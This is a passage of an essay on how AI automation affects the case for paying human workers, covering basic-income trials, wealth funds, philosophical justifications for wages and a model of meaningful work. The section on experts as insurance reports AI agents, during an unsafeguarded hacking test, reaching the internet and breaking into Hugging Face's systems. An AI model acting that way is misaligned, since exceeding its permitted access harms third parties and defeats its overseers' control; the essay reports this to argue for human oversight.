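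The two results are compatible. If people's weekly hours typically differ from the average by about ten hours, a group of 122 leaves a margin of error of almost two hours, too wide to reliably detect a reduction of 1.3 hours. Both trials contradict the fear that people will stop working as soon as they have another income, at least when the payment is too small to live on comfortably.

We can learn much less from the two trials about an economy without wages. The recipients knew that the payments would end and that they would need a job afterwards. Outside donors paid, so nobody's taxes rose. Each town had too few recipients to affect rents, prices or what employers had to offer. Most importantly, both trials measured whether people would keep working, which matters little to the economy if machines do the work. The trials could not test whether the payments would last or whether people could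 live well on them for decades.

Alaska has come closer to a permanent payment. Since 1982 nearly every resident has received a yearly dividend from a fund that the state built with its oil revenue. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with similar states and found no fall in overall employment, though the share of people working part-time was 1.8 percentage points higher. But the dividend has usually been between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, about as much as the American trial paid in one or two months.

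### Who holds the asset and who can stop the payment

People who depend on a payment need to know who can cancel it. The schemes differ more in who has that power than in how much they could pay.

| Scheme | Who holds the asset | Who can stop or cut the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income from taxes | Private owners | The legislature, in any budget |
| Public wealth fund | The state | The legislature or government, without selling the fund |
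| Universal dividend from company shares | A public body, for all citizens | Whoever runs that body; companies can also pay out less |
| Personal investment accounts | Each person | Nobody directly, though markets can fall and owners can sell |
| Job guarantee | Nobody receives an asset | The government, as employer |
| Gift from a company or its founders | The company, a charity or the donors | The donors or trustees |

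Alaska's constitution protects the fund but not the dividend. In 2016, after oil revenue had collapsed, Governor Bill Walker roughly halved the payment, to $1,022. The state's Supreme Court upheld the cut the next year. A similar national fund would need $65 trillion to pay each adult $12,000 a year out of a 5% return. The richest 1% of American households had $55 trillion in late 2025, nearly as much as the bottom 90% combined, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026).

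A Project Syndicate survey of commentators describes the Greek economist Yanis Varoufakis's proposal for a "universal basic dividend". Every company would hand over some of its shares to the public, and everyone would get an equal part of the dividends. American companies' profits after tax are roughly $3.5 trillion a year. If the public owned a tenth of every company and the companies paid out all their profits, each adult would get about $1,300 a year. A yearly dividend of $12,000 per adult would take more than nine-tenths of today's profits. The scheme's advantage is that payments would grow as income moved from wages to profits, without a new vote each year.

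Taxes on capital or compute could pay for these schemes, but capital can move abroad, and Trammell and Patel expect this to get easier. An investor who earns 5% a year and puts all new investment in a low-tax country needs about a decade to have twice as much capital there as at home. At a 100% return, this takes one year. Land cannot move, but they estimate that natural resources provide no more than 5% of total income. Distributing all of that would give each American adult about $5,000 a year. They also recommend heavier taxes on large inheritances. People care less about what their heirs will have than about their own spending, so such a tax does less to discourage saving.

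A tax on compute would also protect some wages by raising the ceiling that the price of compute sets on pay. A tax that doubled the price would raise the mathematician's ceiling from $667 to $1,333 a month, about a fifth of the median college mathematics teacher's pay. But the tax would make the machines' work more expensive for everyone who uses it, and firms could run their computers elsewhere to avoid the tax.

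Under a job guarantee, the government employs anyone who wants work. Giving 20 million people full-time jobs at $15 an hour would cost about $620 billion a year in wages, or 2.3% of national income. That is far less than a basic income would cost, because most adults would not take part. The Mathematical Tables Project was a relief scheme of this kind, and most of its jobs disappeared when the relief agency stopped paying for them.

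AI companies and governments proposed several versions of these schemes in 2026. In April, OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* called for a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth, and suggested shifting taxes from wages to capital. It did not specify how much AI companies would contribute, which would determine whether the fund was large enough to matter. Anthropic has gone further by setting aside shares for its Public Benefit Fund, but the company owns the fund.

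Governments have been more cautious. In January, Britain's investment minister, Jason Stockwood, told the Financial Times that people in government were discussing some form of basic income for workers in industries that AI destroys, though it was not official policy. The United States began opening investment accounts for children in July, under a law passed a year earlier. The Treasury puts $1,000 into the account of each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At 7% a year, this would grow to about $3,400 by the time the child turns 18, or a little over three months of Yang's basic income. The accounts' main strength is that the children own them, but the contributions are far too small to live on.

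Ireland pays 2,000 artists €325 a week under a scheme it has made permanent. The government calls it a basic income, but artists have to qualify for it, so it is a better model for paying mathematicians to understand mathematics than for supporting everyone.

### Political weight without economic weight

Every scheme in the table depends on governments or courts continuing to honour it. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI that replaces labour will weaken society's incentives to care about people and make the already powerful harder to dislodge. Governments have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, and workers could win concessions by striking. Some scholars think democracy spread because industry gave many workers economic power. On that view, people who lost this power could also lose their political rights, and then their basic income.

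Trammell and Patel answer that power can come from being able to cause damage as well as from being needed. AI may let many people do great harm, for example by engineering viruses, and a society could find some milder way to keep power widely spread. They compare this to people going to the gym once their work no longer kept them fit. Kulveit objects that engineered viruses threaten people far more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, and that a government afraid of its citizens' weapons would have a reason to want fewer citizens, or to confine them. He adds that machines could replace the officials and soldiers who can now refuse an order. His reply is stronger, because Trammell and Patel do not say what the milder arrangement would be.

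People without jobs can keep their political influence. American pensioners produce little, yet politicians rarely cut their benefits, because pensioners vote in large numbers and younger voters expect to grow old. This protection lasts only as long as the people who command the police, the army and the computers accept election results. In oil states, citizens' influence seems to depend on the kind of government the country had when the money arrived. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, while the Gulf monarchies give their citizens cheap services and public jobs but little say in government. If that pattern holds for AI, countries should settle who owns the machines while most people still earn wages and can strike.

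Trammell and Patel think redistribution becomes easier as long as democracy lasts, because the state no longer has to let people keep large earnings to encourage them to work. Mowshowitz notes that payments to people without leverage are charity, though the bill would be small compared with total wealth. If national income grew tenfold, $12,000 for every adult would take about 1.2% of it, and the owners would gain little by stopping the payments.

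Alaskans had both jobs and votes when Governor Bill Walker cut their dividend. In 2018 they elected Mike Dunleavy governor after he promised to restore it in full, but the 2025 dividend was $1,000.

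## What justifies paying people for work

Employers seldom have to justify a wage, because they get work in return. Once a machine does the same work for less, anyone who still wants to pay people needs another reason. Mathematicians have started looking for one, but they don't agree much. Baker doubts that they share a view of their value to society, or of why they prize the particular things they do.

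Philosophers and economists have mostly given five reasons for paying people for work. People deserve pay for what they contribute, pay gets them to do what others want done, and it repays those who do their share. Work also gives people things besides money, and some work benefits the public although no customer would buy it. Machines affect each reason differently.

### What people contribute

The American economist John Bates Clark argued in *The Distribution of Wealth* (1899) that in a competitive market workers earn their marginal product, or what they add to output. Clark thought this was fair because it gave people what they had created. He was answering socialists who said that employers robbed their workers.

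N. Gregory Mankiw, a Harvard economist, made a modern version of the argument in "Defending the One Percent" (2013). He imagines a society in which everyone earns the same until an entrepreneur invents something that everyone wants to buy. The buyers benefit and the entrepreneur becomes rich. Mankiw sees no reason for the government to correct the resulting inequality, because he thinks pay should match contribution. He still accepts taxes to fund public services and relieve poverty.

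But a worker's marginal product can collapse while the worker does the same job as before. For example, if machines multiply the supply of labour tenfold and nothing else changes, the wage can fall to about 40% of its old level. On Clark's view, workers would then deserve about 60% less, though none of them had become lazier or less skilled. The economist Frank Knight argued in 1923 that the value of a person's work depends on what other people happen to want and how many others can supply it, and that the worker can take little credit for either.

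Someone who believes in desert can accept this by saying that what people deserve depends on how much they benefit others, which changes with circumstances. A lifeguard on a beach where nobody swims may be brave and strong, but has rescued nobody, and people thank lifeguards for rescues. This reply is consistent, but it offers nothing to workers whom machines replace. Clark's principle would also still favour owners, because he thought that capital, like labour, earns what it adds. Under full automation almost everything would go to the owners of machines, including people who had inherited their shares and contributed only permission to use the machines.

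Wages often don't match contributions. In the 1940s the Langley laboratory paid women hired as junior computers little more than half what it paid similarly qualified men hired as junior engineers, though the women calculated much faster. The engineers had other duties, but these probably don't explain the whole gap.

Machines have made it harder to say who contributed what in mathematics. In a passage that Gamburd quotes, Timothy Gowers expects that finding an amazing proof will one day be no more of an intellectual achievement than spotting a new comet through an amateur's telescope. The amateur has done something useful and may have the comet named after them, but nobody would pay them a professor's salary for it.

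### Getting people to do what others want

Most economists would probably defend wages by their effects, without mentioning whether workers deserve them. High wages for radiologists show students that hospitals want more radiologists, and give the students a reason to spend years training.

G. A. Cohen, an Oxford philosopher, attacked this defence in lectures in 1991. Talented people say they will work less if the government taxes them more, and that everyone therefore gains if they keep the money. Cohen compared them to a kidnapper who tells parents they will get their child back only if they pay. The kidnapper's claim is true only because he makes it true, so it can't justify the payment.

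The comparison is unfair to people who simply want some time for their families. It also leaves out one use of wages. Even a perfectly unselfish student needs to know whether the country is short of radiologists or translators, and wages are a quick way to find out.

Pay serves neither function when nobody wants the effort. If a machine proves a theorem for less than a mathematician could live on, a buyer who cares only about the theorem has no reason to hire the mathematician, and students don't need a signal directing them to that work.

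A government may want work later that it doesn't need now. For example, a country that wants mathematicians in 2040 has to keep attracting students long before then. In *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Koberda (2026) warns that talented students will increasingly see no meaningful future in the subject, and that some mathematicians have already acted on the same doubt. He also says that nobody should lie to students or sell them "nostalgic delusions". Paying them is a more honest way to attract them, but somebody must first decide why the country will need mathematicians.

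Paying for the right thing is also difficult. The economist Robin Hanson proposed that mathematicians give status, pay and promotion to people who fill important gaps in human understanding, even where AI has already proved the theorem. According to Gamburd, he withdrew the idea within hours, reasoning that mathematicians have long had ways to agree on whether a proof is good but have few ways to agree on who has filled a gap. A department that paid for understanding without a way to judge it could end up rewarding people for sounding confident.

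### Surfers and taxpayers

Reciprocity is the idea that people who benefit from others' work should do something in return. The philosopher John Rawls applied it in 1988 when he wrote that people who surf all day off Malibu must find a way to support themselves and have no claim on public money. Philippe Van Parijs, also a philosopher, replied with "Why Surfers Should Be Fed" (1991), which defends a basic income for everyone, including surfers. The social theorist Jon Elster had already made the usual objection to such schemes, that most workers would see them as a way for the lazy to exploit the industrious.

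Van Parijs answers that people live on much that nobody alive created. Suppose two people own an island in equal shares, and one wants to farm all day while the other wants to surf. The farmer can rent the surfer's half, and the surfer can live on the rent without wronging the farmer. Van Parijs extends this to good jobs, because many people would take one at the going wage but cannot get one. Those who hold good jobs have something like a valuable plot of land, so they owe something to those without such jobs.

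In 1996 the British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a compromise, a "participation income" for people who take part in society in some way, including employees, students, carers and volunteers, as well as those too old or ill to work. Participation is hard to check. Officials would either have to ask carers and volunteers to account for their hours, which is intrusive and expensive, or accept almost everyone's word. Atkinson defended the proposal mainly on political grounds. He thought voters would support a payment with a modest condition more readily than one with none, and a light check might be enough to win them over.

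Full automation changes this argument more than the others. The complaint that idle people exploit workers applies only if some people work. If machines produce everything, the surfer lives at nobody's expense except perhaps that of the owners, who aren't working either. Reciprocity then gives no reason to make anyone work, but it also gives nobody a claim to a wage, because nobody needs what they could offer in return.

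AI companies trained their models on papers that mathematicians had put online for free, so perhaps the companies owe them something for that work, though Gowers has doubts about that. Even if they do, they owe it to the people who wrote the papers, so the debt is no reason to hire a mathematician who starts a doctorate in 2027.

### What work gives besides money

In "The Goods of Work (Other Than Money!)" (2016), the philosophers Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog describe four things that people get from a good job: excellence at something, a way to contribute to society, a community and recognition. Because most adults must spend much of their waking life at work, Gheaus and Herzog think a just society should care how it distributes these goods as well as money.

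Academic mathematics offers a lot of all four, which may be why people accept lower pay there than companies would give them. Gowers worries especially about the community. He writes that if machines taught everyone mathematics suited to their own taste, people would lose the pleasure of discussing it with one another.

None of this obviously requires a wage. Choirs and chess clubs offer skill, company and applause, and their members usually pay to join. People will do a job for less if it is rewarding in itself, so its rewards are, if anything, an argument for lower pay. Gamburd mentions the computer scientist Avi Wigderson's suggestion that machines may turn mathematics into a sophisticated version of chess, still fun and challenging but "not paid work".

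The best reply is that a salary gives people time, because someone who has to earn a living elsewhere cannot spend ten years learning algebraic geometry. This is a good argument as long as people need wages to live. A generous basic income would give them the same time, and universities could then provide rooms, seminars and colleagues without paying salaries.

Governments might instead create jobs so that people can have these goods. Elster argued in a 1980s essay on whether there is a right to work that such jobs cannot supply self-respect, because people gain it as a by-product of making something that others value. If the state employs people to dig holes and fill them in again, they know that the jobs exist for their own benefit, and this knowledge prevents them from gaining self-respect.

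The Mathematical Tables Project is a partial answer to Elster, because it suggests that a job can begin as charity and still produce something useful. It was relief work for unemployed New Yorkers, but the Navy wanted the tables enough to keep a smaller version going after the relief money stopped. Such jobs would be much harder to arrange under full automation, because a machine could always produce the same thing more cheaply.

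People still respect some skills that machines have surpassed. Magnus Carlsen is famous for beating other people at chess, even though a phone plays better than he does. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that a task probably doesn't become meaningless because an AI could do it better, and that people could still spend years on a very hard problem. Gamburd, who quotes him, replies that society valued mathematics as knowledge, and not just as something people love doing. Amodei seems right about skill and recognition. But Gheaus and Herzog's list also includes contributing to society, and the chess comparison doesn't show that people would still do that.

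### Work that matters

People can enjoy a task and still mind that it makes no difference. In 2026 an economist on an online forum, with mathematicians in mind, wrote a small model of people who care how much their work matters. In this model, being the first to settle a question counts as work that matters, but rediscovering what a machine has already found does not.

The model divides capital into machines that work alone, K₁, and tools that people work with, K₂. Total output is

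Y = A·K₁ + K₂^α·L^(1−α)

Here L is the number of workers, A is what a unit of capital produces when it works alone, and α measures how much tools matter to human work. Owners move capital from tools to machines until it earns the same in both uses:

α(K₂/L)^(α−1) = A

This gives K₂/L = (α/A)^(1/(1−α)). Labour's marginal product, which stands for how much work matters, is (1−α)(K₂/L)^α. Substituting the first expression into the second gives

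(1−α)(α/A)^(α/(1−α))

If α is a third, the last exponent is a half, so making machines four times as productive halves what a worker adds. The workers are as capable as before, but they have fewer tools because capital has moved to where it earns more.

The model then shares all output equally, so nobody is poor. People's wellbeing depends on both consumption and how much their work matters. To see what can happen, suppose there is one unit of capital per worker, and that wellbeing is

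W = 1 / (w/c + (1−w)/m)

where c is consumption, m is labour's marginal product and w is the weight people put on consumption. Both c and m start at 1. This formula makes consumption and mattering complements, so plenty of one only partly makes up for losing the other.

| Machine productivity A | Consumption per person | How much work matters | Wellbeing, w = 0.5 | Wellbeing, w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
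| 1/3 (machines only just worth using) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4/3 | 1.67 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 1.35 |
| 16/3 | 5.50 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 64/3 | 21.42 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 1.19 |

People who care equally about both are worse off at every later stage, even when they consume 21 times as much. People who put nine-tenths of the weight on consumption gain until output is about five times its starting level, and then begin to lose. So there can be a best amount of automation. If people can easily trade one good for the other, wellbeing eventually grows without limit.

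Wellbeing always dips at first, however people weigh the two goods. When machines are only just worth using, capital produces almost the same whether it goes to machines or to tools for people, so moving some of it to machines adds hardly any output. But each unit moved takes tools away from people, which immediately makes their work matter less.

Wage subsidies don't help, because they raise pay without raising what workers add, and in this model workers already have an equal share of the money. The loss comes from owners deciding where to put their capital without counting the effect on how much other people's work matters. A tax on what the machines earn would do better. At A = 4/3, taking half of those earnings and sharing it equally would move some capital back into tools. Output would fall by about 6%, and labour's marginal product would rise by about 41%.

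The economist who built the model calls marginal product an imperfect measure of mattering. A parent who reads to a child adds nothing to national output, but few would say the reading doesn't matter. The model's result also depends on how readily people would trade mattering for riches, which nobody has measured.

Another commenter asked whether you would ban machines that had always solved the problems in your field, making the answers more expensive for everyone else, so that people would need you. The economist agreed that this would be hard to justify for a single field, and said the real worry was a world with no interesting problems left for anyone. The model therefore gives little reason to protect mathematicians in particular. It is a better argument for slowing automation when most people would lose work that matters to them at about the same time.

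### Experts as insurance

In May 2026 Daniel Litt argued for paying people to understand what machines do, as insurance against losing control of them. This reason for paying mathematicians does not depend on whether they enjoy the work or whether anyone wants their theorems.

A case from July suggests what the insurance would cover. Gamburd recounts that OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of an unreleased model without its usual safeguards. AI agents running on the model got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took about a week to establish that its own agents were responsible.

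The premium would be small. The salaries of tenured and tenure-track mathematicians at American four-year institutions total roughly $1.5 billion a year, or about one part in 18,000 of national income. The insurance would be worth buying if it cut the yearly chance of a disaster costing a full year's national income by one in 18,000. Nobody can say whether mathematicians would cut it by that much, but the required reduction is small enough that the idea isn't foolish.

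A weak point of this argument is that understanding a proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not let anyone predict what a model will do next. Mathematicians would have to work on the machines as well as the theorems, and some have started. Gamburd mentions Xiaoyu He, who argues that many unsolved problems in AI safety are essentially mathematical, and Mike Winer, a theoretical physicist who left the Institute for Advanced Study to work on understanding models. But a government could hire such people directly, without paying for number theory.

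Machines that prove theorems will probably be able to explain them too. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, asks why anyone should expect AI to be excellent at proving theorems and incapable of explaining them. But insurance is for cases where people cannot trust the machine, and then they can't simply trust its explanation either. Someone has to know enough to notice when the explanation is wrong.

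It can already be difficult, even for experts, to work out what a machine has proved. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol are leading experts on fluid equations, but when they wrote the first paper about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes construction, they still needed AI, and used Claude and ChatGPT most heavily to decipher what OpenAI's paper stated. They then checked the results against that paper, and two colleagues compared them with the Lean code. They do not claim to have verified the construction. But they could check the machines' output against one another and say what they had not checked, which a beginner could not have done.

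Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, emphasises keeping knowledge alive. He says the main risk is that people who would have taken doctorates and become "custodians of the mathematical tradition" will no longer want to. In July he had explained the danger with a thought experiment in which a pandemic kills every mathematician and nobody else. The books would survive, but no one would know what to do with them, and reviving the subject would take decades. He fears that the same could happen slowly, without any deaths, if people stop putting in the years it takes to become an expert.

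He also tells a story about how people become experts. At about eleven he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which implies that no cube is the sum of two smaller cubes. He wrote out the differences between successive cubes, 7, 19, 37 and 61, and then the differences between those, 12, 18 and 24, which go up in equal steps. He never got near a proof, but he had found the method that Prony's staff used to fill seventeen volumes with logarithms. When a teacher later covered difference sequences, he understood them much better for having found them himself.

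If experts learn in this way, a country that wants custodians has to pay people to struggle with problems that machines have already solved. Such work is closer to firefighters' training than to digging holes, which is what Elster would perhaps call it. Nobody needs the water that firefighters spray in practice, but they keep their self-respect because the practice prepares them for real fires.

Gowers admits that mathematicians urgently need good ways to explain why a large pool of experts is worth having. Thomas Koberda answers that people have to understand mathematics to have any idea of what is going on around them, which he calls epistemic self-governance. In Koberda and Kontorovich, Kontorovich replies that mathematicians needn't persuade society. He says some people will always choose to study mathematics and will want to learn from human experts, so there will be demand for experts.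 He assumes, as a stated axiom, that people prefer human teachers. Even if he is right, students need money to pay their teachers, and most students or their parents get it from wages.

Gamburd argues that a proof counts as mathematics only when mathematicians accept it, so they should withhold acceptance until somebody understands the proof and can show others why the result is true. Terence Tao proposed a similar standard in August. He would treat a proof that nobody can properly explain as incomplete, even if a computer has checked it, and would publish a result only if its authors could give experts a clear talk on it.

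Mathematicians can enforce this in their own journals, prizes and appointments, but not on an engineer who only needs to know that a statement is true, because a proof checked by Lean is enough for that. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind says that mathematicians who believe mathematical truths exist independently of people should welcome the ones machines find, whether or not anyone understands them. Mathematicians have authority as judges only as long as companies and governments want their approval. A taxpayer who doesn't care about that approval has no reason to pay for their judgement.

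### Three workers

The reasons apply very differently to a human computer in 1950, a mathematician in 2026 and an office worker under full automation.

| Reason for pay | Human computer, 1950 | Mathematician, 2026 | Office worker, full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Holds, though machines have begun to lower the value of the work | Holds for teaching; weak for theorems that a machine can prove cheaply | Worth at most the cost of the computing that would replace it |
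| Incentive | Holds: employers need the arithmetic | Holds for teaching, and for expertise that takes years to build | Lapses |
| Reciprocity | Holds | Holds | Lapses, because nobody needs the work |
| Other goods of work | Hold, more in some offices than others | Hold, though many young mathematicians feel less motivated | Hold, but people can get most of them without a job |
| Public benefit | Holds only through what the tables are for | Holds for some number of experts | Holds for the few who oversee machines |

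It was easy to justify paying a woman who worked as a computer at Langley in 1950, because engineers wanted her results, she did her share, and she worked among colleagues. The laboratory already owned an early automatic computer but still needed people for most of its calculations. Over the next two decades that need ended. The first two reasons disappeared with it, and no one had a public reason to keep paying her to calculate.

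Mathematicians in 2026 can still appeal to all five justifications, but these support different jobs. Contribution and incentives mostly support teaching. The wish for insurance supports keeping experts, perhaps thousands worldwide. These may not be the experts universities now employ, since a government that wants this insurance might prefer people who study AI systems to people who study prime numbers. A university that stopped valuing research and kept only teaching would still have good reasons to pay most of its mathematics staff.

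The public-benefit argument can justify paying only a small share of office workers. A rich country can easily afford to pay several thousand people to understand mathematics. It might even pay one worker in a hundred to check what machines do in law, finance and administration, which would be about 1.6 million people in the United States. A few more could earn a living from customers who insist on a human, but by assumption most people who receive an invoice or a report don't care who prepared it.

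The best claim to an income left to office workers is the one Van Parijs made for surfers who choose not to work. No living person made the land, and generations of people produced the knowledge and text from which machines learned, so everyone could reasonably claim a share of the income from both. But this is an argument for giving people an income whether or not they work, and is not a reason for employers to hire them.
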